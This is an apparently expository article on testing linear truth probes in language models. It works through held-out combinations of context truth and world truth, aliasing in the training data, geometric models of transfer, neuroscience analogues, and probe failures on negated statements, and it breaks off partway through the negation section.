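# Testing truth probes on held-out combinations of context truth and world truth

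## Truth in the context, truth in the world, and the four cells of the design

A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates, from a language model's internal activations, whether a statement in the model's input is true. Researchers use such probes to study how models represent facts, and some propose them as lie detectors. When other text surrounds the statement, "true" becomes ambiguous, because a sentence can be true according to a story, premise or instruction but false in reality, or the reverse. A probe trained only on statements where the two kinds of truth agree could be tracking either one. Testing it on well-chosen combinations that were absent from training can show which one it tracks.

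### Activations, probes and AUROC

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation that a probe takes as input.

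The experimenter has to choose which layer and token to probe. To make this choice, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, swapped single activations between a prompt that ended in a true statement and one that ended in a false statement, and measured how much the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and the punctuation after it, and for LLaMA-2-13B they chose the punctuation token at layer 15. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that probe accuracy was usually low in early layers and often highest in the middle ones.

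A linear probe multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight vector $\theta$ and adds a constant, giving the score $\theta \cdot x + b$. The vector $\theta$ is the probe's direction, and two methods of finding it are common in this literature. Logistic regression adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the scores, converted into probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible. A difference-in-means probe (Marks and Tegmark call it a mass-mean probe) subtracts the average activation of the false examples from that of the true ones. If some other feature overlaps with truth in activation space but varies independently of it, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, while the difference in means still points along truth. If the other feature varies with the label, both methods include it in their directions.

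Researchers only partly understand why a model would have a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy transformer that develops one when trained on certain data. In that data, true statements tend to appear beside other true statements and false statements beside other false ones, so telling the two apart helps the model predict what comes next.

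The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A probe that scores below 0.5 still carries information, but its ranking is reversed, so flipping the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 raises its AUROC to 0.9. AUROC also ignores the constant $b$, so it measures how well the direction ranks examples, regardless of where the threshold between "true" and "false" lies.

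### One story, four kinds of statement

Take a story whose author has moved Paris to Italy and left the rest of the map alone.

| Statement | True in the story (context truth) | True in reality (world truth) | Do the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Italy | yes | no | no |
| Paris is in France | no | yes | no |
| Rome is in France | no | no | yes |

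Each row is a cell of the design. The Rome statements fill the agreement cells and the Paris statements the disagreement cells.

Most of the probing literature has aimed at world truth. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to factuality and explicitly exclude compliance, which they illustrate with a prompt that asks for a wrong answer about Paris, followed by "Paris is in Egypt". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise separates factual correctness from context grounding, because faithfully following a false context is acceptable for grounding but not for correctness.

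The last column of the table, agreement, is a third label. Let $c$ be context truth, $w$ world truth and $a$ agreement, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. Then $cwa = 1$ in every row, so each label is the product of the other two. There are no other labels of this kind, because four cells can be split into two pairs in only three ways. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the general form of this fact, which is that any function of two binary variables can be written uniquely as the sum of a constant, a term for each variable and a term for their product. The average activation in each cell is such a function, so the differences between these averages are a mixture of a context-truth part, a world-truth part and an agreement part.

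Four sentences can illustrate the cells but are far too few to fit a probe. Both statements that are true in the story end in "Italy", and both statements whose context truth and world truth agree begin with "Rome", so a probe for context truth or for agreement could succeed by detecting a single word. In a usable dataset, the stories move many cities between many countries.

### Training on two cells

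Six pairs of cells can serve as training sets. Each pair holds one of the three labels constant, and because $cwa = 1$, the other two are either equal in both cells or opposite in both cells.

| Training cells | Constant label | Labels left identical |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy; Rome is in France | agreement (always yes) | context truth and world truth |
| Paris is in Italy; Paris is in France | agreement (always no) | context truth and world falsehood |
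| Rome is in Italy; Paris is in Italy | context truth (always yes) | world truth and agreement |
| Paris is in France; Rome is in France | context truth (always no) | world truth and disagreement |
| Rome is in Italy; Paris is in France | world truth (always yes) | context truth and agreement |
| Paris is in Italy; Rome is in France | world truth (always no) | context truth and disagreement |

When the labels for context truth and world truth are always opposite, they are no easier to separate than when they are always equal, because changing the sign of a linear probe's weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other.

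A context-truth probe needs training statements that are true in the story and others that are false in it, and four of the six sets contain both. The set of agreement cells and the set of disagreement cells each confound context truth with world truth. The sets whose statements are all true in the world, or all false, confound it with agreement. World-truth probes have the same problem. For example, a probe trained only on statements that are true in the story may learn to detect where the story departs from reality, which matches the labels perfectly but is not the same as truth.

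Statisticians call this problem confounding or aliasing. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a chemical process run only at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and at 200° with 1.5%. The yields differ, but no analysis of the data can determine whether temperature or catalyst made the difference. According to *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, the estimate for one effect is then the sum of two effects, and it is right only if the unwanted one is small. Similarly, the difference in means over the two agreement cells is the sum of a context-truth part and a world-truth part. Calling the result a world-truth direction assumes that the context-truth part is negligible.

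*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses "perfect aliasing" to mean that the candidate labels agree on all the training data, and calls a training set "identified" with respect to two labels if they differ on at least one example. The most common truth-probe dataset is a list of plain statements without context, so it has no statements that are true in context but false in the world, and it covers only the agreement cells of the grid.

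Whichever two cells are used for training, labels that are equal on them are opposite on the two cells left out. For example, context truth and world truth are equal on the agreement cells and opposite on the disagreement cells. A probe trained on the agreement cells will therefore rank the disagreement cells perfectly by world truth (AUROC 1) if it tracks only world truth, and backwards (AUROC 0) if it tracks only context truth. Scores in between depend on how the model arranges the three parts in its activations.

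### Training on three cells

With three cells in training, no two labels are identical, but they are still far from independent. Suppose the cells are of equal size and "Rome is in France" is left out. Context truth and world truth then agree in one of the three remaining cells and differ in two. Each has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 8/9, and their covariance is −4/9, so their correlation is −0.5. The same arithmetic applies to the other cases.

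| Cell left out | Context truth and world truth | Context truth and agreement | World truth and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is in Italy | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is in France | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rome is in France | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Two labels that match on the missing cell correlate negatively across the remaining three cells, and two labels that differ on it correlate positively.

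Training on three cells is better than training on two, because a probe that tracks only the wrong label can no longer score perfectly on the training cells; its AUROC is 0.75 at best. But a perfect fit to three cells still doesn't show that a probe uses context truth. If "Rome is in France" is left out again, consider the score $1 - w + a$, which uses world truth and agreement but no context-truth feature. It equals +1 on both statements that are true in the story and −1 on "Paris is in France", so it separates the three training cells perfectly by context truth. On the missing cell it equals +3, which ranks a statement that is false in the story above all the true ones. No such score can fit all four cells, because context truth is the product of world truth and agreement, and no weighted sum of two binary labels reproduces their product.

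### What the test has to hold out

Most papers already hold out some statements at random for testing. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and use the other 20% when they test on that same dataset, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses a 70/30 split for an experiment on exam questions. Such splits can detect a probe that has memorised its examples, but they can't detect aliasing, because the held-out statements come from the same cells as the training statements, where the two labels are identical. A probe that tracks the wrong label scores exactly as well as one that tracks the right label, and more data from those cells doesn't change this. Jayabahu reports two probes that are both perfect on held-out statements from the agreement cells but nearly opposite on the disagreement cells.

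Testing on a new topic is harder for a probe but may likewise fail to separate context truth from world truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic statement reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on factual-recall tasks when no prompt preceded the statements. This is good evidence that the probe detects something broader than arithmetic, but it doesn't show which kind of truth the probe tracks, because the two never differ without a surrounding text.

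Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings and have a standard test for it. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contrasts this test with ordinary cross-validation. To pass, a decoder (neuroscientists' word for a probe) has to generalise across conditions as well as across the noise of single trials. In the textbook case, the stimuli are red and blue triangles and circles, and a decoder trained on the shapes of the red stimuli has to report the shapes of the blue ones.

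In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that followed a cued rule, either to repeat their last choice or to switch, and did so equally well. While the cue was on the screen, a decoder could read the rule from the first monkey's neurons on unseen trials, but fell to chance on unseen conditions. In the second monkey, the rule transferred to unseen conditions better than any other variable. Two animals are a small sample, but the first monkey's results show that a decoder can do well on unseen trials and still fail completely on unseen conditions.

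AUROC is undefined on a single held-out cell, because every statement in the cell has the same context truth and the same world truth, which leaves no positives to rank against negatives. We can still count how many statements fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold, but that count depends on $b$, and a new context may shift all the scores up or down together. Centring does not solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's mean before they apply a probe, which is sensible when the dataset holds both classes, but if a single cell is centred on its own mean, its scores fall on both sides of zero whatever its label.

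The held-out cell needs a partner from the opposite class, and the choice of partner decides what the comparison can show. Take context truth as the target and "Rome is in France" as the held-out cell:

- Against "Rome is in Italy", a probe that tracks only world truth also scores 1, so the comparison cannot rule it out. A probe that tracks only agreement scores 0.5.
- Against "Paris is in Italy", the world-truth probe drops to 0.5, because both statements are false in reality, but a probe that tracks disagreement now scores 1.

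Scoring fresh statements from each partner cell separately covers both possibilities. Where the data allow it, holding out the two disagreement cells together is simpler, because together they contain true and false examples of each label.

### Contexts that reverse every answer

The story about Paris changes some facts and leaves others, so one text fills all four cells. Many experiments instead use a context that reverses the truth of every statement. Let a flag $f$ be +1 in an ordinary context and −1 in a reversing one. Context truth is then world truth multiplied by the flag, $c = fw$, and agreement equals the flag. Ordinary contexts supply the agreement cells, and reversing contexts supply the disagreement cells. The tables above apply unchanged, but the wording of the prompt now reveals agreement, whereas in the Paris story the model would have to infer it for each city.

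Negation has this form. "Paris is not in France" is false, and removing the "not" makes it true. The two labels are the truth of the whole sentence and the truth of its affirmative version, and the flag is the sentence's polarity. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature that could be mistaken for truth here, because Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

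An instruction to lie to a particular person gives the same grid. In Jayabahu's experiments, a model should report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The listener's role is the flag, and the prescribed answer takes the place of context truth. Jayabahu explicitly links this setup to negation, with role corresponding to polarity.

Premises marked as false are harder to fit into the four cells. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise marked correct or incorrect, followed by a statement that depends on it. Suppose the prompt marks "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect. A model that follows the prompt should favour June as the month of the city's shortest day, while one that relies on its own estimate of the premise should favour December. Schouten and colleagues score these two policies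 separately, since no probe can satisfy both. But denying a premise does not always reverse what follows from it. For example, four children who are not playing in some water may still be wet. A statement that the context leaves open has no context truth, so it belongs in none of the four cells.

Either label can differ from what the model believes. Whoever built the dataset assigns world truth, and the model may never have learned the fact or may have learned a popular error instead. Marks and Tegmark limit the first risk by using only simple statements that their models very likely know, but they concede that such statements cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed. Schouten and colleagues add that a probe may pick up what a person mentioned in the text would think. Context truth records how the experimenter interprets the story or instruction. Even if a probe recovers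 either label perfectly, this shows only that the information is linearly available in the activations. As Jayabahu points out, it does not establish whether the model uses that information.

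## How the geometry of activations decides the score on held-out cells

Most truth probes respond partly to context truth and partly to world truth. A simple model of the average activation in each cell shows how this mixture determines the score on held-out cells, for any choice of training cells.

### Four averages and three vectors

With $c$ and $w$ again +1 or −1 for context truth and world truth, the average activation in a cell is

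$$\mathbf{m}(c,w)=\mathbf{m}_0+c\,\mathbf{a}+w\,\mathbf{b}+cw\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Bold letters are vectors in activation space. The vector $\mathbf{m}_0$ is the average of all four cells, $\mathbf{a}$ carries context truth, $\mathbf{b}$ carries world truth and $\mathbf{d}$ carries agreement. (Agreement now appears as the product $cw$, which frees the letter $a$ for a vector.) In the story that moves Paris to Italy, the averages are:

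| Statement | $c$ | $w$ | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | +1 | +1 | $\mathbf{m}_0+\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$ |
| Paris is in Italy | +1 | −1 | $\mathbf{m}_0+\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{d}$ |
| Paris is in France | −1 | +1 | $\mathbf{m}_0-\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{d}$ |
| Rome is in France | −1 | −1 | $\mathbf{m}_0-\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$ |

So far this assumes nothing about the model, because four vectors can always reproduce four averages. An experimenter with data from all four cells can solve for the vectors. For example, $\mathbf{b}$ is the sum of the two averages for statements that are true in reality, minus the sum of the two for statements that are false in reality, all divided by four.

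To make the scores easy to calculate, we assume that the vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are at right angles to each other, as in the theory of Yang and colleagues, and that individual activations scatter around their cell's average equally in every direction. Real activations satisfy neither assumption exactly. Let $A$, $B$ and $D$ be the lengths of the three vectors.

### The direction that each training set produces

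A difference-in-means probe for world truth, trained on the agreement cells, uses the average activation for "Rome is in Italy" minus the average for "Rome is in France" as its direction. This difference is $2(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$. The agreement vector cancels, and context truth and world truth have equal weight in it.

On the disagreement cells, the true average minus the false one is $2(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})$. The probe ranks these cells correctly if that difference has a positive dot product with the probe's direction. Since

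$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})=B^2-A^2,$$

the ranking is correct only if $B$ is greater than $A$. Nothing in the training data affects this comparison. The model has already fixed the two lengths, and the experimenter finds out which is greater by testing on the disagreement cells.

If context truth is held fixed instead, so that every training statement is true in the story, the probe's direction is $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$. The context-truth vector doesn't affect this direction, whatever its length, because it shifts both training cells by the same amount. Among statements that are false in the story, truth and falsehood differ along $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{d}$, so the probe transfers only if $B$ is greater than $D$.

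When the probe is trained on three cells, the coefficient of $\mathbf{b}$ in its direction is twice the size of the coefficients of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. Suppose "Rome is in France" is held out. The two remaining statements that are true in reality average $\mathbf{m}_0+\mathbf{b}$, and the only remaining false one is "Paris is in Italy", so the direction is $2\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$. To score the held-out cell, we compare it with a statement from the opposite class. The probe ranks it correctly against "Rome is in Italy" if $2B^2$ exceeds $A^2$, and against "Paris is in France" if $2B^2$ exceeds $D^2$.

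| Training cells | Direction for world truth | Condition for ranking the left-out cells correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement cells | $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ | $B>A$ |
| Disagreement cells | $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}$ | $B>A$ |
| True in the story | $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$ | $B>D$ |
| False in the story | $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{d}$ | $B>D$ |
| Any three cells | $2\mathbf{b}\pm\mathbf{a}\pm\mathbf{d}$ | $2B^2>A^2$ and $2B^2>D^2$ |
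| All four, equally large | $\mathbf{b}$ | no cells left out |

For a context-truth probe, exchange the roles of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and those of $c$ and $w$.

When the four cells are the same size, the probe's direction is $\mathbf{b}$, and the probe ranks every pair of cells correctly as long as $B$ isn't zero. If agreement cells make up a share $p$ of both the true and the false statements, the direction is $\mathbf{b}+(2p-1)\mathbf{a}$, and the probe ranks the disagreement cells correctly if $B^2$ exceeds $(2p-1)A^2$. If $A$ is twice $B$, the disagreement cells must make up more than 37.5% of the training data. If $A$ is only 1.2 times $B$, about 15% is enough. Adding a few disagreement examples to a large ordinary dataset may therefore change very little.

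This depends little on whether the probe uses difference in means or logistic regression. When the scatter is Gaussian and equal in all directions, logistic regression with enough data finds the same direction as difference in means from any two cells or from four balanced ones, but the two methods can differ with three cells.

### From lengths to scores

To turn lengths into an AUROC, scale the probe's direction to length 1 and suppose that the scores within each cell follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the averages of two cells are $s$ apart along the direction, then the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one has mean $s$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive,

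$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When $B=2$ and $A=1$, training on the agreement cells gives the direction $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, which has length $\sqrt{5}$. The agreement cells are $2\sqrt{5}\approx4.47$ apart along this direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. The disagreement cells are $2(4-1)/\sqrt{5}\approx2.68$ apart along it, which gives an AUROC of 0.971.

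Swapping the lengths, so that $B=1$ and $A=2$, leaves the score on the agreement cells at 0.999, because the length of $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ doesn't change. On the disagreement cells, the separation becomes −2.68 and the AUROC falls to 0.029. The score on the training distribution is therefore exactly the same for a model in which the probe works on the disagreement cells and a model in which it ranks almost everything there backwards.

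When the lengths are close, training on a third cell can raise a probe's score from below chance to above it. With $B=1$, $A=1.2$ and $D=0$, a probe trained on the disagreement cells scores 0.345 on the agreement cells. Adding "Rome is in Italy" to its training data raises the score on fresh statements from the agreement cells to 0.633, which is still poor.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix collects these scores, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The matrix below uses $A=2$, $B=1$ and $D=1$, and every probe has world truth as its target.

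| Trained on | Agreement cells | Disagreement cells | True in the story | False in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement cells | 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Disagreement cells | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| True in the story | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.500 |
| False in the story | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.977 |
| All four cells | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The bottom row is high everywhere because balanced training removes $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ from the direction. But it scores only 0.921 on the agreement cells, well below the 0.999 of the probe trained there. An experimenter who chose the probe with the best validation score on ordinary statements would therefore choose the agreement-trained probe, which fails on the held-out cells. The whole matrix can also be high whatever the training set. For example, no entry falls below 0.971 when $B=2$ and the other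 two lengths are 1. So a high score on held-out cells after narrow training is evidence about the model, whereas a high score after training on all four cells shows only that some direction works for all of them.

A probe can score 0.500 even when the activations represent world truth. The probe trained on statements that are true in the story is at chance on statements that are false in the story, but a probe trained on those statements scores 0.977. Both sets of activations represent world truth, but along perpendicular directions, because $B$ equals $D$. If the model didn't represent world truth among statements that are false in the story, every entry in the column for those statements would be 0.500.

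A score far below chance means that the probe's direction carries over to the held-out cells with its sign reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus* gives a clear example from brain recordings.

The paper reports that a classifier trained on neural activity to decode a player's own position on a screen, left or right, scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the player had chosen and 0.32 for the prey the player had not chosen. Both scores were far from what shuffled labels produced, and the paper interprets the 0.32 as an inverted axis. Marks and Tegmark found a related effect in language models. Their probes, trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text, did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were anti-correlated. The way an experimenter splits the data can also push a score below 0.5, so such a score needs checking before it is attributed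 to the geometry of the activations.

The matrix is also asymmetric. Training on the agreement cells and testing on statements that are true in the story gives 0.736, while the reverse gives 0.841. The reverse scores higher because the agreement cells are further apart ($2\sqrt{5}$ against $2\sqrt{2}$), which makes them the easier test. The angle between the two directions is the same in both cases, so the higher score doesn't show that the second training set produces a more general probe.

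### The angle between two contexts' directions

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their example uses shapes and colours. A probe learns to tell squares from circles among red objects and then has to do so among blue ones. Let $\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}$ be the differences between the average square and the average circle in each colour, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The probability of an error on blue objects is approximately

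$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma_{\text{blue}}}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{blue}}$ is the standard deviation of the blue scores within a class.

To prove this, we centre the blue activations on the midpoint between their two class averages, so that the averages lie at $+\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}/2$ and $-\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}/2$. Projecting them onto the red direction multiplies their distance from zero by $\alpha$. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the error rate is the share of a bell curve that falls on the wrong side of zero. It is 50% when the cosine is 0 and higher when the cosine is negative. The measured errors followed this formula closely in a deep network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data.

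With perpendicular vectors, the cosine depends only on their lengths. Between statements that are true in the story and statements that are false in it,

$$\alpha=\frac{B^2-D^2}{B^2+D^2},$$

and between the agreement cells and the disagreement cells, $A$ replaces $D$. For contexts that reverse every answer, this second version compares ordinary contexts with reversing ones. Lengths of 2 and 1 give a cosine of 0.6. In the worked example with unit noise, that means an error rate of about 9% alongside the AUROC of 0.971. The error rate also assumes a threshold at the midpoint of the new context's class averages, which takes labelled examples from that context to locate. AUROC needs no threshold.

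The condition $B > A$ applies even when $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ aren't perpendicular, because the cross terms in $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})$ cancel. But the angle between them changes how far apart the cells are. If $B=2$, $A=1$ and the angle is 60°, training on the agreement cells gives a score of 0.946 on the disagreement cells, and the reverse gives 0.993. Unequal noise can produce a similar gap between the two scores. When the scatter is much wider in some directions than in others, the plain cosine can also predict transfer badly. The Mahalanobis cosine, which takes the scatter into account, may do better.

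Why would a trained network have an interaction vector like $\mathbf{d}$ at all? Yang and colleagues solve the training of a simple linear network exactly. Let $\nu_x$ be the squared length of the interaction vector divided by that of the concept vector in the network's inputs, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in its training targets. The cosine at the end of training is

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

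It reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Hand-made labels for separate concepts have no interaction, but Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction targets may have one because they are samples from a distribution. Linear networks differ greatly from transformers, so the formula is better as evidence that perfect transfer isn't guaranteed than as a forecast for any particular model.

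They also prove that two common kinds of nonlinearity weaken the alignment in wide two-layer networks. To test this on Google's Gemma 4, they replaced the nonlinear function in one block with the identity and measured 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The cosine rose for all 18. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17, but the average gain was only about one percentage point, and none of the concepts concerned truth.

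### Cross-condition generalisation

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the score from the neuroscientists' test on unseen conditions the cross-condition generalisation performance. They average it over all ways of choosing the conditions to leave out. A variable is in an "abstract format" if this score is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions. They also measure a parallelism score, which is the cosine between the directions from different conditions, for the pairing of conditions that maximises it.

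Their illustrations of possible geometries translate directly into the four-cell model:

- **Random positions.** With many neurons, randomly placed averages are nearly perpendicular, which makes $A$, $B$ and $D$ about equal. A decoder can read all three labels, but every transfer between complementary pairs of cells is at chance.
- **Clusters.** Only one of the three vectors has any length. That label transfers perfectly and the other two are unreadable.
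- **A square.** The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have length and $\mathbf{d}$ has none. A decoder trained on one label while the other is fixed transfers perfectly.

The square arrangement, which machine-learning researchers call disentangled, doesn't protect a truth probe against aliasing. Training on the agreement cells still gives $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, and if the sides of the square are equal, the score on the disagreement cells is exactly 0.5. A probe trained on ordinary statements will therefore mix the two kinds of truth even if the model represents them separately.

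Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had to work out which of two unmarked contexts was in force. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context with about 0.9 accuracy, but the cross-condition score was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image, the cross-condition score was about 0.8. They found the same gap between ordinary decoding and cross-condition generalisation in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and large or small. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read every split from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two trained splits generalised across digits better than chance.

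The monkeys' behaviour offers some evidence that transfer measures something useful. In all three brain areas, the cross-condition score for context was significantly lower on error trials than on correct ones, by 0.065 to 0.107. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.053 to 0.069 on average, but these drops were much more uncertain and not significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the significance tests suggest.

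Averaging over splits can also hide differences that matter for truth probes. In the transfer matrix above, the four ways to train on two cells and test on the other two give 0.029, 0.029, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.26, which is not close to any of them. If two splits had given 0.97 and the other two 0.03, the mean would have been 0.5, as if there were no relation.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies both measures to language models. A decoder is trained to tell two hidden contexts apart using one pair of stimuli, then tested on another pair. The decoder's ordinary accuracy and cross-condition score, and the parallelism score, all increase with depth and are highest in the upper layers. If truth behaved the same way, the middle layers, where truth probes are often most accurate, might not be the best for transfer. This is a conjecture,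 because the contexts in that work aren't truth values.

### Exclusive-or features

In 2024 Sam Marks, first author of *The Geometry of Truth*, described a reason to expect linear probes to transfer badly even between contexts that seem unrelated to the label. The reason involves the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them holds and is therefore agreement with the sign flipped.

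Suppose a model represents whether a statement is true, whether it concerns geography, and the exclusive-or of the two. A researcher trains a truth probe only on geography statements. Among these statements, the exclusive-or separates true from false as well as truth does, so the probe uses both. On other topics, the exclusive-or has the opposite relationship to truth. If the model represents it as strongly as truth, the two contributions cancel and the probe's accuracy drops to chance. This probe corresponds to $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$ with $B=D$ in the four-mean model, with topic in place of context truth.

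This can happen even if the topic doesn't correlate with truth, as long as the topic is constant in training. Every dataset holds many features constant, so if models represented all exclusive-ors strongly, probes should almost never transfer, yet they often do.

Marks expected that models don't represent such combinations. He took true and false statements about cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A model has no obvious use for the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word 'not'". But a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B classified held-out statements by this feature almost perfectly, and the same was true for every exclusive-or he tried. After he shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a simple "or" of the two features achieves. This is evidence against the idea that any high-dimensional network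 produces these features by accident.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose remarks had prompted the experiment, replied that such derived features are less salient than basic ones, meaning that activations vary less along them. They may be side effects of other computations, or useful so rarely that training gives them little weight. A probe would then rely mostly on the basic feature. He added that even a probe that uses both could still classify everything correctly, because the stronger feature would outweigh the reversed one. This also holds in the four-mean model. If truth is twice as long as the exclusive-or, the cosine is 0.6, so the separation between true and false shrinks by 40% but keeps its sign.

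Marks's data fit this reply fairly well. When he sorted the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements. This is consistent with the near-perfect exclusive-or probes, because how well a probe can read the exclusive-or depends on the length of $\mathbf{d}$ compared with the noise, whereas how well a truth probe transfers depends on the length of $\mathbf{d}$ compared with $\mathbf{b}$. With unit noise, $B=6$ and $D=2$, a balanced probe for the exclusive-or scores 0.998, and a truth probe trained in one context scores almost exactly 1 in the other.

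*Compressed Computation* (2025) found one possible source of the difference in a toy network that computes many logical "and"s at once. Both a basic feature and an exclusive-or can be read from the network's neurons, but the exclusive-or needs larger readout weights, with a norm about 2.4 times that of the weights for the basic feature. Most probe training penalises large weights, so it would favour the basic feature. It is unknown whether a language model's exclusive-ors arise in the same way.

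Marks and Shah still disagreed about how novel the problem was. Shah saw it as a familiar case of two features that coincide in training. He is formally right, since truth and its exclusive-or with a constant feature are aliased in the same sense as in the four cells. Marks's concern was practical, because a researcher can balance a dataset for a few known features but not for every logical combination of everything the model represents, so a probe's safety depends on those combinations being weak.

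For a truth probe, at least one of these exclusive-ors may not be weak. Shah allowed that some exclusive-ors are useful enough to count as basic features. One possible example Shah gave was whether a "Yes" or "No" after a statement is correct, which depends on both the statement and the answer. Context truth has the same form when a context reverses every answer, because it is then world truth multiplied by the context's flag. Computing it helps a model continue such a text correctly, so $A$ may well be greater than $B$. Negation is the most common context of this kind, and Marks's truth probes transferred poorly from statements without "not" to statements with it.

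## Affirmative and negated statements

Negation is the simplest context that reverses every answer, and it was the first for which researchers showed that a truth probe must account for a second axis. In the grid below, the truth of the whole statement replaces context truth, and the truth of the bare proposition (the statement without its "not") replaces world truth.

| Statement | Whole statement | Bare proposition | Cell |
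|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true | agreement |
| Paris is in Italy | false | false | agreement |
| Paris is not in France | false | true | disagreement |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | false | disagreement |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements has therefore seen only the agreement cells, and negated statements supply the held-out disagreement cells.

### Probes that failed on "not"

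In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small neural networks that classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data, and the accuracy was high enough to suggest a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

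Their probes were first trained on six topics of mostly affirmative statements and tested on a seventh, either scientific facts or companies. For a second test, on negated statements, the training data also included the seventh topic's affirmative statements and some negated statements from the other topic (companies if the seventh was scientific facts, and vice versa). The table gives the accuracies.

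| Test topic and layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, last layer | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Facts, fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Facts, eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| Companies, last layer | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| Companies, fourth from last | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Companies, eighth from last | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

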